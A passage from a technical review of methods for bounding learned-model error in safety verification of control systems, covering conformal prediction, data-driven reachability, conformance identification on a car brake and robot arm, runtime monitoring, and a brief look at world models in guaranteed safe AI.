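The 95.95% is also doubtful. It comes from Chebyshev's inequality, which says that an average over N runs misses the true mean by more than δ with probability at most variance/(δ²N). For the first position coordinate, the published variance limit of 0.007, with δ = 0.01 and N = 1,000, gives 7%. The paper reports 0.28%, which would require δ = 0.05. The proof also applies the inequality to one state and input at a time, although the guarantee needs the averages to be accurate for all states and inputs at once.

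Both papers assume that the simulator is close to reality, and both leave measurements on real robots to future work. Like the proofs against equations, they bound ‖h − m‖ but not ‖f − h‖. A detailed simulator probably makes the second term smaller, but only tests on the machine can show by how much. The simulator's friction coefficients, delays and contact rules are approximations too, and the cruise-control tests by Tran and colleagues showed that even a small difference can invalidate a proof. A simple model and a simulator can also agree with each other and both be wrong, if they leave out the same effect, such as a wet floor. Only measurements on hardware can reveal such effects, and they bring back the difficulties of sampling a real plant.

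### World models in guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want similar proofs for advanced AI systems, with a model of the surrounding world in place of h. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The proof covers only the world model. One critic, commenting on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, dismissed the idea that anyone could build an over-approximation of the world that is both sound and tight enough to be useful, and added that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. Supporters reply that the model need not be exact, provided it allows for everything that can really happen, and that a monitor can check this during operation. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes guarantees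 "relative to a formal model", with a backup controller and a monitor that compares observations with the model. Monitoring is therefore useful because it checks the assumption behind the proof, but it does not show that a useful world model is feasible outside narrow domains. Ammann directs ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme, a £59 million British effort that Dalrymple launched, originally to demonstrate such guarantees on cyber-physical systems. The programme has since cancelled a planned call for cyber-physical projects and put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes the change to faster AI progress than expected, not to problems with world models. Software is also easier to start with because a program's code is already a formal object, although the proof still depends on assumptions about the hardware that runs it.

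## Probabilistic bounds from held-out trajectories

Conformal prediction bounds the model's error using recorded runs of the plant. It doesn't require a smoothness assumption or equations that engineers trust, one of which is needed for a bound that holds everywhere in D. The plant's dynamics may be noisy, discontinuous or impossible to write down. However, the bound holds only with a chosen probability, and only for runs like the recorded ones.

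### Ranking the errors

Engineers first finish training the network. They then need calibration data, which are n recorded runs that played no part in the training, and they proceed as follows:

1. Roll the model out from the start of each calibration run and compute a score that measures how far the prediction was from the recording.
2. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an acceptable risk α and take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score as the bound. The brackets mean rounding up.

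With 99 runs and a risk of 5%, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest score. If that score is 0.4 m/s, the model's error on a new run will be at most 0.4 m/s with probability at least 95%.

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. If the new run comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100. It exceeds the 95th smallest old score only if it is among the five largest of the 100, which has a probability of 5/100.

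The argument requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Scores from independent runs of one machine under fixed conditions are exchangeable. Training the model on the calibration runs would break this property, because the model would fit those runs better than new ones.

The argument does not use the plant's smoothness or number of dimensions. In the earlier table, covering a 12-dimensional domain at a spacing of 0.1 took a trillion samples, but 99 runs are enough here in any number of dimensions. At a risk of 5%, the rule needs at least 19 runs, because with fewer the rank exceeds n and there is no finite bound.

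### One score per run

A safety check requires an error bound at every step of a rollout. Errors in a rollout build on earlier ones, so a run with large early errors tends to have large later ones. The 20 steps of a run are therefore not exchangeable, and each run counts as one data point, not 20.

One solution is to calculate a separate bound for each step and split the risk between them. This works because the probability that at least one step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities (the union bound). A 5% risk over 20 steps leaves 0.25% per step. The rank 0.9975(n+1) must not exceed the number of runs n, so this takes at least 399 runs. With exactly 399, the bound at each step is the largest error recorded at that step.

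The alternative is to score each run by its largest normalised error. Engineers use separate data to find the typical error at each step, divide the run's error at each step by it, and keep the largest ratio. If the typical speed error is 0.02 m/s at the first step and 0.2 m/s at the twentieth, and the conformal rule gives a ratio of 2.5, the bounds at those steps are 0.05 m/s and 0.5 m/s. A run whose score is at most 2.5 stays within the bounds at every step, so 99 runs are enough for a rollout of any length.

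Which method gives tighter bounds depends on how strongly errors at different steps are correlated. Suppose the error at each of 20 steps is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the errors are perfectly correlated, a bound of 1.96σ covers 95% of runs, but splitting the 5% risk evenly across the steps gives 3.02σ. If the errors are independent, both methods give about 3.02σ.

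In practice the difference can be small. In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, both methods led to almost the same safety guarantees on most tasks, though splitting the risk did better on one drone task. The paper attributes this to error bounds that stayed similar over time. It compares guaranteed probabilities of safety, which can be equal even when one method's error bounds are wider.

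Normalising matters more. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a plant with five states, one of which had 20 times as much noise as the others. Without normalising, the final set had 554 times the volume it had with normalising, because the noisy state determined the width in every direction.

### What the probability refers to

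The 95% is an average over the random draw of both the new run and the calibration runs. Once engineers have recorded the calibration runs, the bound is fixed, and the share of future runs that stay within it may be above or below 95%. Huang and colleagues calculate that, with 100 calibration runs, this share is below 95% for 43.6% of possible calibration sets.

A guarantee for the specific calibration set drawn requires a higher score as the bound. With 59 runs, engineers use the largest score. This bound covers less than 95% of future runs only if all 59 recorded runs came from the 95% with the lowest scores, which has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. The engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the bound covers at least 95% of future runs. With 100 runs, they can use the second largest score.

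Huang and colleagues repeated the calibration 1,000 times with 100 runs each. Coverage fell below 95% in 3.7% of the repeats with the stricter rule and in 44.2% with the usual one. The stricter rule made the final sets 27% larger in volume, but only 6% larger with 1,000 calibration runs.

Even when a guarantee holds for the particular calibration set that was drawn, its coverage is averaged over future runs. If 10% of a car's runs are on wet roads, a bound that holds on every dry run and half of the wet ones still has 95% coverage. Failures also add up over many runs, so at this coverage a car that makes 100 runs a day could exceed its bound five times a day.

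### From error bounds to reachable sets

Reachability programs can use these bounds directly. In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (2023), Hashemi, Qin and colleagues trained a network to predict a whole run from its starting state. They used a verification program to compute a set containing the network's predictions for every allowed starting state, and enlarged that set by the conformal bound. If the error on a new run is within the bound, the run is inside the enlarged set.

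The calibrated error at step 20 already includes 20 steps of drift, so engineers don't need the recursion with L, which adds ε at every step. They also don't need to check that each set lies inside D. Instead, the bound applies to runs from the same distribution as the recorded ones, so it depends on the controller and starting states used in the recordings.

The 2023 method split the total risk between every component of the state at every step, which makes 1,200 shares for a quadcopter with 12 states and 100 steps. With a total risk of 0.01%, the ranking rule needs about 12 million calibration runs. *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) gives a figure of 24 million using a stricter formula. Its own method scores each run by its largest weighted error and needs only about 10,000 runs.

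They also trained the network to reduce a chosen high quantile of the scores instead of the average squared error, because a network trained on the average can have a few very large errors, and these determine the conformal bound. They adjusted the weights on the errors at the same time.

The method was tested on a simulated quadcopter with a neural controller over five seconds, using 20,000 calibration runs. Of 300,000 new runs, 99.99% had errors within the bound, matching the target. The enlarged sets contained all 10,000 runs checked.

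The error bound in this method is a box aligned with the state's components, which makes it larger than necessary when errors in different components are correlated. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) therefore aligns the box with the directions in which the errors vary most. It also replaces the single large network with several small ones, each predicting one segment of the run directly from the starting state. The paper applies this method to the quadcopter and to a powertrain model with 27 states.

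### Training a controller together with its guarantee

The methods of Hashemi and colleagues analyse a finished controller. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* introduces ReCORS, which also trains the controller. In each round, ReCORS collects runs with the current controller, retrains the dynamics network on them, and then updates the controller to increase reward and keep the predicted sets away from unsafe states.

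Sorting scores gives an optimiser no useful gradient, so a second network, used only in training, estimates the size of the error for each state and input. The final guarantee comes from fixing the controller and applying the conformal rule, with a 10% risk, to 1,000 new runs.

They then took 2,000 more starting states, rolled out the model from each, and put the calibrated error box around every predicted state. If all the boxes from a starting state avoid the unsafe set, that starting state passes. With p for the share that pass and N for their number, the guaranteed probability of safety is

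(p − √(ln(2/δ)/2N)) · (1 − α) · (1 − δ)

The square-root term corrects for having tested only N starting states, and δ is the accepted probability that this correction is too small. With N = 2,000, α = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the result is at most 0.83 even if every starting state passes, so the guarantee still allows up to 17% of runs to be unsafe. A smaller α would raise this maximum but widen the boxes.

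The tests covered seven simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, lane following, flying drones past obstacles, and a car-navigation task with 72 inputs. On the pole task, ReCORS had a useful guarantee for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds, while none of the five competing methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. On two of the drone tasks, some competitors matched its guarantees, but their drones had learned to stay almost still. On several tasks, competitors earned more reward but were much less safe.

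The theorem behind the formula assumes 90% coverage for every individual starting state, but conformal prediction guarantees it only on average over starting states. Subtracting α from the first factor, instead of multiplying by 1 − α, seems to repair this gap because it requires only average coverage. The change lowers the limit by about 0.3 percentage points.

### Larger robots

Verification programs lose precision every time a set passes through a nonlinear function. Nath, Yin and Chou (2026), in *Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators*, reduce the number of such passes by describing the plant in more coordinates, chosen so that the dynamics become nearly linear. For example, suppose a plant has the equations

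x₁(k+1) = 0.9x₁(k), x₂(k+1) = 0.5x₂(k) + x₁(k)²

With z = x₁² as a third coordinate, z(k+1) = 0.81z(k), and all three equations are linear. Most plants have no exact linear description like this, so Nath and colleagues train one network to compute the new coordinates and another to convert them back. A linear step can be applied to a set exactly, so CROWN has to bound only these two networks, not the dynamics at every step.

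They also design a linear controller in the new coordinates to follow reference paths from a planner. A conformal bound on the largest normalised error accounts for the difference between the linear model and the plant. They compute this bound either for a single reference path or once for all paths from the same planner. Computing it once saves time but gives wider sets.

| Simulated system | States | Steps | Target coverage | Measured coverage | Width per state with a shared bound |
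|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicycle | 3 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 2.6 times |
| Planar quadcopter | 6 | 100 | 99% | 100% | 15 times |
| 3D quadcopter | 12 | 200 | 99% | 100% | 1.9 times |
| Hopping robot | 11 | 225 | 99% | 100% | 1.3 times |
| Swimming robot | 28 | 400 | 95% | 99.5% | 1.4 times |

The last column compares the shared bound with a bound for one path. It is calculated here from the published volumes, assuming they are natural logarithms. By the same calculation, the 2024 method of Hashemi and colleagues gave sets about four times as wide per state on the 3D quadcopter. Nath and colleagues computed their sets for that system in 0.7 seconds, compared with 36 minutes for an earlier method of theirs that did not use the linear description.

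Each bound came from only 100 calibration runs. At a risk of 1%, the rule selects the largest score, and there is a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) that the error bound covers less than 99% of future runs. Being 95% confident of 99% coverage would take 299 runs. The measured coverage was higher than the target, probably because the sets have to contain runs from every allowed starting state and are therefore larger than necessary for any single run. The conformal guarantee doesn't account for this extra margin.

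### When the controller changes

A new controller takes the plant to new states, so runs under it are no longer exchangeable with the old ones. Calibrating on a simulator, as Hashemi and colleagues do, causes the same problem if the simulator differs from the plant. A car's surroundings can also change, and *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the possible causes of a shift.

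The most direct remedy is to record new calibration runs with the new controller. Fifty-nine runs are enough for 95% coverage with 95% confidence, but the plant has to make them before any bound shows that they are safe.

Engineers can instead reweight the old runs. If 10% of the calibration runs were on wet roads and 30% of future runs will be, each wet run should get a weight of 3 and each dry run a weight of 0.78. For a new controller, the weight of a run is the probability that the new controller would have produced the recorded inputs, divided by the probability that the old controller would have. The plant's behaviour cancels out of this ratio because the plant responds to the same inputs in the same way under both controllers.

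The weights can become extreme. If the new controller is 10% more likely than the old one to choose the recorded input at each step, the weight after 100 steps is nearly 14,000, and one run can outweigh all the others. If neither controller acts randomly, the new one would almost never repeat the recorded inputs exactly, so there are no usable weights. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) says that the difficulty of computing such quantities, especially in high-dimensional spaces, has limited the practical use of conformal methods under changed conditions.

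A robust bound requires only a limit on how much conditions change. Let τ be the largest difference in any event's probability between the old and new conditions. If τ is at most 0.15, a bound that covers 95% of the old runs covers at least 80% of the new ones. To guarantee 80% coverage of the new runs, engineers therefore use roughly the 95% bound, which is the 9,502nd smallest of 10,000 scores instead of the 8,001st.

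Hashemi and colleagues tested this in 2024 by increasing the noise in their simulators. On the quadcopter, with a target of 80%, the robust bound covered 88.6% of the new errors and the ordinary bound covered 70.9%. Both the robust and the ordinary reachable sets still contained every quadcopter run they checked. On an unstable oscillator, with a target of 77%, the robust sets contained 95.9% of the runs and the ordinary sets contained 56.5%.

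A robust bound can never guarantee coverage above 1 − τ, where τ is the size of the change, so it can guarantee 95% coverage only if τ is smaller than 5%. Computing the bound also requires knowing τ. Hashemi and colleagues estimated it from 300,000 simulated runs, but engineers with even a small fraction as many runs from the real machine could calibrate on those directly.

Huang and colleagues choose a score that changes little when the controller changes. They use least squares to fit a linear model, rather than a neural network, to the data, and score each run by the model's error when given the inputs that the controller applied. For a linear plant, this error is the sum of a part caused by noise, which is the same under any controller, and a part caused by inaccuracy in the model. The reachable sets allow for every input in a stated range, so they also cover inputs that the old controller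 never used.

The experiment used 100 runs of a simulated plant with five states and random inputs for calibration, then changed the conditions. For comparison, it also calibrated two other scores that depend on where the states themselves lie. The table shows the share of runs that stayed inside the sets at all five steps, averaged over 20 calibrations. The target was 95%.

| Test conditions | Score: prediction error | Score: distance from the model's reachable set | Score: distance from the average state |
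|---|---|---|---|
| Same as calibration | 100% | 98.2% | 97.7% |
| Starts at the corners of the starting set | 99.98% | 62.1% | 73.8% |
| Feedback controller | 100% | 97.0% | 83.0% |
| Corner starts and an extreme constant input | 100% | 66.7% | 11.3% |

The sets based on prediction error, however, had about six times the volume of the others. They were still smaller than the sets from an older method that was given the true limit on the noise, by a factor of 2.6 for one type of noise and tens of millions for another. But the older method covers every possible noise sequence, not just 95% of runs.

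The guarantee for a new controller also needs a number ρ that bounds the model's contribution to the score for every allowed starting state and input. Adding 2ρ to the bound then covers any controller in the stated range. The factor is 2 because the model's errors may have made the calibration scores too low and may make the new scores too high. But ρ is a worst-case bound on the model's error, which conformal prediction was supposed to make unnecessary. Huang and colleagues leave finding it from data to future work.

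When the plant and the model are both linear, the model's errors are small and easy to bound. The tests with changed controllers lasted a quarter of a second and used only the linear plant. A neural network model of a nonlinear plant can be badly wrong on inputs it has not seen, so I would not expect the same robustness from it without a separate bound on its error.

### How far outside the bound

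A conformal bound limits how often the error exceeds a value, but not by how much. With 99 calibration runs, the four largest scores could be just above 0.4 m/s or as high as 9 m/s, and the bound would be 0.4 m/s either way. As in the cruise-control example, those four runs may be the ones with hard braking.

Liu and colleagues, who proved the lower bound on sampling discussed earlier, also show when a small missed probability rules out a distant miss. Besides the earlier conditions on the plant and the starting set, this requires that no part of the starting set is too unlikely as a starting point. Every ball of radius r around a reachable state then has a probability of at least

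ρ · (r / (2R·e^{LT}))ᵈ

Here d is the number of state variables, and ρ measures how evenly the starting states are spread, with 1 for a uniform distribution. As before, L is the plant's Lipschitz constant, T is the length of a run and R is the radius of the starting set. If the probability that a run ends outside the predicted set is smaller than the formula's value, every reachable end state lies within r of that set.

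For LT = 1, R/r = 10 and uniform starting states, the value is 0.00034 for two state variables and about 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for six. In both cases, a risk of 5% is far too large to rule out a distant miss. Like the earlier bound, this is a worst case. Without such conditions, however, no coverage below 100% can rule out a distant miss.

The number of calibration runs needed grows in proportion to 1/α, so a risk of one in a million takes about a million runs, or 116 days of continuous driving at ten seconds per run. Calibrating separately for conditions that engineers already know to be dangerous takes far fewer runs. For example, 59 recorded emergency stops are enough for a 95% bound on emergency stops, however rare they are in ordinary driving. Dangerous conditions that nobody thought to record can still fall in the 5% of runs that the overall bound does not cover.

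## Bounds fitted to tests on the real machine and checked in operation

Conformal prediction adds a margin to a finished prediction. Engineers can also represent uncertainty in the model itself by adding unknown disturbances to its equations, just large enough to account for every test recorded on the real machine. A reachability program can use the resulting disturbance set W directly.

### Three kinds of conformance

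A test case is a starting state and a sequence of inputs, and an output is a quantity that sensors measure, such as speed or braking torque. A model is reachset-conformant to a plant if, at every time step of every test case, the model's reachable set contains every output the plant can produce. If a conformant model cannot reach an unsafe output, the plant cannot reach one either. Lützow and Althoff (2024), in *Reachset-Conformant System Identification*, call conformance necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the plant.

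Two stricter relations transfer other properties as well as safety. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) order them as follows in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*.

| Relation | What the model must reproduce | What carries over to the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Every output, one time step at a time | Safety: outputs the model cannot reach |
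| Trace conformance | Every whole sequence of outputs | Also properties that link outputs at different times |
| Simulation conformance | Every sequence of states together with its outputs | Also properties of the states |

They illustrate the difference between reachset and trace conformance with a pendulum at rest. Suppose a single disturbance at the start moves its angle by either +a or −a, and the angle does not change over the next step. The reachable set is then {−a, a} at both steps. A sequence that goes from +a to −a stays inside these sets, although the pendulum cannot move that way. Reachset conformance is therefore enough to prove that the angle never exceeds 2a, but proving that it never jumps from one side to the other requires trace conformance.

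If an error bound ε holds everywhere in D, simulation conformance holds for as long as the plant stays in D, because every step of the plant is a step of the model plus some disturbance from W. Reachset conformance is a weaker condition, so it is easier to establish from data, and it doesn't require measurements of the full state.

Lützow and Althoff argued in 2024 that engineers can usually achieve trace conformance only approximately. The 2026 method handles all three relations with the same kind of calculation. On a simulated quadcopter, the trace-conformant models had reachable sets only 1% wider than the reachset-conformant ones, and the calculation for 200 tests took 1 second instead of 6.7. The simulation-conformant models had sets 67% wider. The reachset-conformant models reproduced none of the unseen output sequences, so engineers who need guarantees beyond safety should not expect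 them from these models.

### Finding the smallest disturbance set

Lützow and Althoff identify the disturbance set in four steps:

1. Fix a model, which can be a set of equations or a trained network.
2. Insert unknown quantities where the model may be wrong. They can act on the state, on a measured output or on a coefficient inside the equations.
3. For each recorded test, calculate the model's prediction without disturbances and how strongly each unknown quantity would move each later output.
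4. Find the smallest ranges for the unknown quantities that make the reachable sets contain every measurement.

The last step is a linear program, which minimises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to linear inequalities. Standard solvers handle large ones quickly.

Suppose a model predicts a car's speed, and engineers allow a disturbance of at most a at each step and a sensor error of at most b. After k steps, the measured speed can differ from the prediction by at most ka + b. The largest differences in the recorded tests after one to five steps are 0.05, 0.09, 0.10, 0.12 and 0.15 m/s. The program minimises the sum of the five widths ka + b, which is 15a + 5b, while keeping each width at least as large as the recorded difference. The solution is a = 0.02 and b = 0.05, which gives widths of 0.07, 0.09, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.15 m/s. The differences after two and five steps determine this solution,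 and the other three could change a little without affecting it.

With a = 0 and b = 0.15, the sets would also contain every reading, but they would be wider at the early steps. The choice matters much more beyond the recorded horizon, where after 50 steps the first solution allows a difference of 1.05 m/s and the second only 0.15 m/s. Five-step tests cannot show which is right, so the tests should last as long as the predictions the safety check will use.

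If the model is nonlinear, the program uses a linear approximation of it along each test's predicted path, and the reachable set must then also allow for the approximation error. When Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff left out this allowance, the share of quadcopter tests that a simulation-conformant model reproduced fell from about 90% to 70% as the disturbances grew.

The result also depends on where engineers put the unknown quantities. Lützow and Althoff compared their method with one that allows errors only in the measured outputs. Averaged over four simulated systems, the restricted method gave reachable sets 1.88 times the size of those from the true model, compared with 1.00 times for their method.

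They also built models entirely from data, by evolving formulas with genetic programming, and found a problem relevant to neural networks. Some formulas predicted the training data well but had enormous reachable sets. A formula may divide by a number that is close to zero for a few unusual inputs. These inputs are unlikely to appear in the training data but much more likely to appear in the whole sets of inputs that a reachability program works with. Ordinary genetic programming failed to give a usable conformant model in 30% of cases. Adding the size of the reachable set to the training loss for the last few rounds reduced the failure rate to about 0.1%.

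### Tests on a real car

Lützow and Althoff fitted a simple model of a car's motion to 84 short recordings from EDGAR, an automated research vehicle, and checked it on 304 other recordings. The predicted sets contained 98.9% of the new measurements when they took the car's dimensions as known, and 93.6% when they also fitted the dimensions to the data.

The model with more fitted parameters did worse on new data, as often happens with small data sets. The new recordings were also longer, ten time steps instead of six, so this also tested extrapolation.

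Making the uncertainty sets 1.2 times as large raised the figures to 99.2% and 97.6%. Only a factor of 3 brought every measurement inside for both models. Lützow and Althoff attribute this to outliers in the data, which engineers could remove. That is reasonable for a faulty sensor reading, but if the outlier is a real movement of the car, the bound needs to cover it. The factor of 3 also came from the same recordings used to check it, so it does not show that another 304 recordings would pass.

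Any such method can directly show only that the bounds contain the recorded measurements. Conformance, by definition, covers every test case and everything the plant can do, and Lützow and Althoff acknowledge that a finite number of samples can check it but not prove it in general.

### How many tests a guarantee takes

The later papers add a statistical guarantee. Suppose the linear program fits p ranges to m tests, and a new test is exchangeable with them. The expected coverage, meaning the probability that all measurements of the new test lie inside the predicted sets, is then at least

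1 − p/(m + 1)

The reason is similar to the ranking argument in conformal prediction. Suppose the linear program is solved with all m + 1 tests, including the new one. With p unknowns and a unique solution, at most p tests would change the solution if removed. If the new test is not one of them, solving without it gives the same solution, so the bound already contains it. Each of the m + 1 tests is equally likely to be the new one, so the new test falls outside the bound with probability at most p/(m + 1).

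With p = 1, this is the familiar rule that the largest of m scores covers a new one with probability m/(m + 1). Each additional range lowers the probability by as much as the first. Because m is the number of tests, not readings, recording each test at a higher rate does not raise the probability.

The formula gives the average coverage over possible sets of tests. For p = 6, an average coverage of 95% requires 119 tests, but being 95% confident that the fitted sets cover at least 95% of future tests requires 208.

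Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff checked these guarantees on a KUKA industrial robot arm. Giving each unknown quantity in the arm's equations its own range would have required at least 24 ranges. They reduced the number to 7 for reachset and trace conformance by tying some ranges together. With 200 recorded half-second tests, the formula guarantees 96.5% coverage, and the measured coverage was 98%.

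The tests used to fit the bound and the new tests used to check it were random excerpts from the same 34 recorded trajectories. The guarantee therefore covers only other excerpts from those trajectories, and the arm could do worse on a movement unlike any of them.

The method also makes better use of the data than fitting the ranges on some tests and rescaling them on the rest. It covered at least 90% of new tests in all 50 repetitions on the quadcopter, while the split version fell below 90% in up to 12 of them. But if engineers choose tests that push the machine hard, the coverage applies to tests chosen that way, not to ordinary operation.

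### The brake study

Lützow and colleagues applied the method to a real car brake on a test bench. They ran eight tests, varying how they conditioned the brake beforehand (the run-in) and the state of the disc during the recorded stop.

| Test | Run-in | Disc at the recorded stop |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Below 200 °C, dry | 25–50 °C, dry |
| T2 | Below 400 °C, dry | 25–50 °C, dry |
| T3 | Below 400 °C, dry | 50–100 °C, dry |
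| T4 | Above 200 °C, dry | 0–25 °C, dry |
| T5 | Above 400 °C, dry | 25–50 °C, dry |
| T6 | Below 200 °C, wet | 50–100 °C, dry |
| T7 | Below 200 °C, dry | 0–25 °C, wet |
| T8 | Below 200 °C, dry, corroded disc | 100 °C or more, dry |

For T8, they wetted the disc and stored it for several days to let it corrode. Each run-in consisted of 20 braking applications. Every recorded stop began at a speed equivalent to 100 km/h and used a constant commanded pressure of 54 bar, and each recording lasted 1.5 seconds.

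Lützow and colleagues had to fit six coefficients in the physics model. These include the rate at which pressure builds up, the friction at the start of the stop and offsets in the pressure and torque sensors. When they fitted the model to each test separately, the coefficients differed considerably. With one set of coefficients for tests T3 to T8, the model's mean squared torque error was 0.020, compared with at most 0.008 for the separate fits. The usual remedy would be a separate model for each combination of conditions, but even a coarse division gives 96 combinations.

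Instead, they kept the single set of coefficients and let each one vary within a range. The linear program gave ranges of ±1.30 for the pressure build-up rate (fitted value 2.66), ±0.63 for the pressure sensor, ±0.27 for the torque sensor and zero for the other three. The resulting sets contained every measurement from T3 to T8, as the fit required, and also every measurement from T1 and T2, which were not used in the fit.

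This is a check on unseen data, but an easy one, because T1 and T2 were dry stops at moderate temperatures and the wet and corroded tests were used to fit the ranges. Leaving out T7 or T8 would have been a harder test.

#### A neural network for the hydraulic unit

Carmakers often buy components whose inner workings the supplier keeps secret. To imitate this, Lützow and colleagues treated the hydraulic unit as a black box and trained a neural network with 16 hidden neurons on its recorded behaviour. The network predicts the next pressure from the last ten measured pressures and the last ten commands. The researchers inserted 18 unknown quantities: one in the input to each hidden neuron, one in the network's output and one in the pressure sensor.

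The linear program set 16 of the 18 ranges to zero, leaving ±0.34 for the sensor and ±1.74 for a single neuron. That neuron applies tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, and a shift of ±1.74 in its input can move the output from 0 to ±0.94. The fitted model therefore treats this neuron as almost entirely unpredictable and the other 15 as exact. The ranges minimize the program's objective while containing the data, so they do not necessarily show where the network is wrong.

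The resulting sets contained all the pressure measurements from the eight tests, but they were wider than the physics model's sets. Lützow and colleagues attribute the extra width to the network's approximation error. No tests were left to check the network on.

#### What the formula gives for these tests

The brake paper states the formula but does not apply it to its own tests. The table applies it, using the paper's numbers of ranges and tests.

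| Model | Fitted ranges (p) | Tests (m) | Guaranteed expected coverage | Tests needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics model of the brake | 6 | 6 | 1/7, or 14% | 119 |
| Neural network for the hydraulic unit | 18 | 8 | none | 359 |

For the network, the formula gives 1 − 18/9 = −1, which gives no guarantee. Even the 14% overstates the guarantee, because the method calls for building the underlying model from separate data. Lützow and colleagues fitted the physics model's coefficients to the same six tests as its ranges, and they trained the network, which has 353 weights, on the same eight tests that later set its ranges. New tests are therefore not exchangeable with the tests used to set the ranges.

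According to the paper, eight tests are enough only to demonstrate the procedure, and a useful guarantee would take considerably more, under a wider range of conditions and with varying commands. Every recorded stop used the same commanded pressure, so 119 more like them would still give no guarantee for a driver who pumps the pedal.

Fitting fewer ranges would reduce the number of tests needed. Three of the physics model's six ranges came out as zero, and if only the other three were fitted, 59 tests would be enough for 95%. Engineers would have to choose those three before seeing the tests used to fit them, for example by using a small earlier set of tests.

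### Combining models of separate parts

A car has many parts, and the complete car exists only late in development. Lützow and colleagues proved that if each part's model is reachset-conformant, so is the model of the whole, whether the parts are connected in a chain, side by side or in a feedback loop. The feedback case requires the input to depend only on earlier outputs.

In a chain, the argument goes part by part. The real pressure lies in the set that the hydraulic model predicts. The friction model takes that whole set as input, so its predicted torques must include the torque that the real pressure produces. In a feedback loop, the same argument goes one time step at a time.

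They connected the hydraulic network to a small friction model in this way and predicted torque directly from the commanded pressure. The combined model's sets contained the measurements without further fitting, but they were wider than those of the physics model, which used knowledge of the hydraulics and fitted the pressure and torque ranges together.

Testing parts separately can greatly reduce the number of tests. If a system has four parts with three variants each, engineers can test 12 parts instead of 81 combinations. The statistical guarantee carries over to the combined model, but the number of tests it requires depends on the total number of fitted ranges across all parts. The friction model has 3 ranges, which brings the total to 21, so a 95% guarantee needs 419 tests. Each part's tests must also resemble the conditions inside the complete system. A hydraulic unit tested alone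 with smooth commands may receive very different commands from a real brake controller.

### When the machine changes

A new supplier, a software update or a worn part can make old tests unrepresentative. Lützow and colleagues keep the model's equations in such cases and change only the disturbance set. If new tests exist, they look for the smallest set W′ that contains the new measurements and also contains λW, a scaled copy of the old set. The factor λ lies between 0 and 1:

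- With λ = 1, the new set must contain the whole old one. This suits an unchanged machine for which more data have arrived.
- With λ = 0, the calculation ignores the old data, which suits a machine that has changed completely.
- Values in between let the set shrink gradually as new tests accumulate.

To try this out, they doubled the gain of the brake's pressure controller, which made the pressure build up faster. In a ninth test, the measurements fell outside the old model's predicted set between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds after the start. With λ = 0.99, the update widened the range of the build-up rate from ±1.30 to ±1.71 and the range of the torque sensor from ±0.27 to ±0.73. The new sets contained all the measurements from the ninth test, as the calculation requires.

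Lützow and colleagues chose λ = 0.99 by judgment, reasoning that a single new test should not outweigh the older ones and that the change was unlikely to make the brake much more predictable. The update reacts quickly, but it does not restore a measurable guarantee. With six ranges and one test of the changed brake, the formula gives a value below zero, and the older tests no longer count because they came from a different machine.

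When engineers have to decide before any new test has been run, they can enlarge the old set by a margin based on experience and check whether the machine would still be safe. Lützow and colleagues offer this as a temporary precaution with no statistical guarantee. In the brake test, the torque sensor's range needed to be 2.7 times as large after a change to the pressure controller, but an engineer adding a margin might well have widened only the pressure ranges.

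### Comparing the model with the machine during operation

Even a bound that held in every test can fail later, so engineers can keep checking it while the machine runs. After each step, a program compares the new measurement with the model's prediction:

‖x(t+1) − g(x(t),u(t))‖ ≤ ε

If the measurements are exact and the state and input were in D, one violation proves that the worst-case bound is false. It does not show what caused the error, and the machine may still be safe. A probabilistic bound allows some violations. If it holds on 99.9% of steps and the controller takes ten steps per second, a violation about every 100 seconds is normal, so engineers have to check whether violations occur more often than the bound allows.

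A step without a violation shows only that the bound held on that step, and sensor noise makes even that less certain. If each measurement can be off by η, the program has to allow for noise in both the new state and the old state that the model starts from, which raises the limit from ε to ε + η + Lη. With ε = 0.02 m/s, η = 0.05 m/s and L = 1, the limit is 0.12 m/s, and a true error of up to 0.22 m/s, 11 times the bound, can go unnoticed.

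Comparing the model with the machine over several steps helps detect persistent errors. If the model is wrong by 0.05 m/s in the same direction at each step, the error may never exceed the one-step limit. Over seven steps, these errors add up to 0.35 m/s, and the measured difference is at least 0.25 m/s even with the least favourable noise. The bound allows only 0.24 m/s over seven steps, so the program will always detect the violation.

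### Bounds that adjust themselves

Adaptive conformal methods use these comparisons to change the bound as the machine runs. A simple version starts with a bound q and a target miss rate α. After every step it applies

q(t+1) = q(t) + η(miss − α)

where miss is 1 if the error exceeded q(t) and 0 otherwise, and η now stands for the size of the adjustment. With α = 5% and η = 0.1 m/s, each miss raises the bound by 0.095 m/s and each hit lowers it by 0.005 m/s. The bound stays level if there are 19 hits for every miss.

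The guarantee follows from adding up the adjustments. If no error exceeds B, the bound can never rise much above B, because it only rises after a miss. The total of all adjustments is therefore limited, and over T steps the miss rate is at most

α + (B + η)/(ηT)

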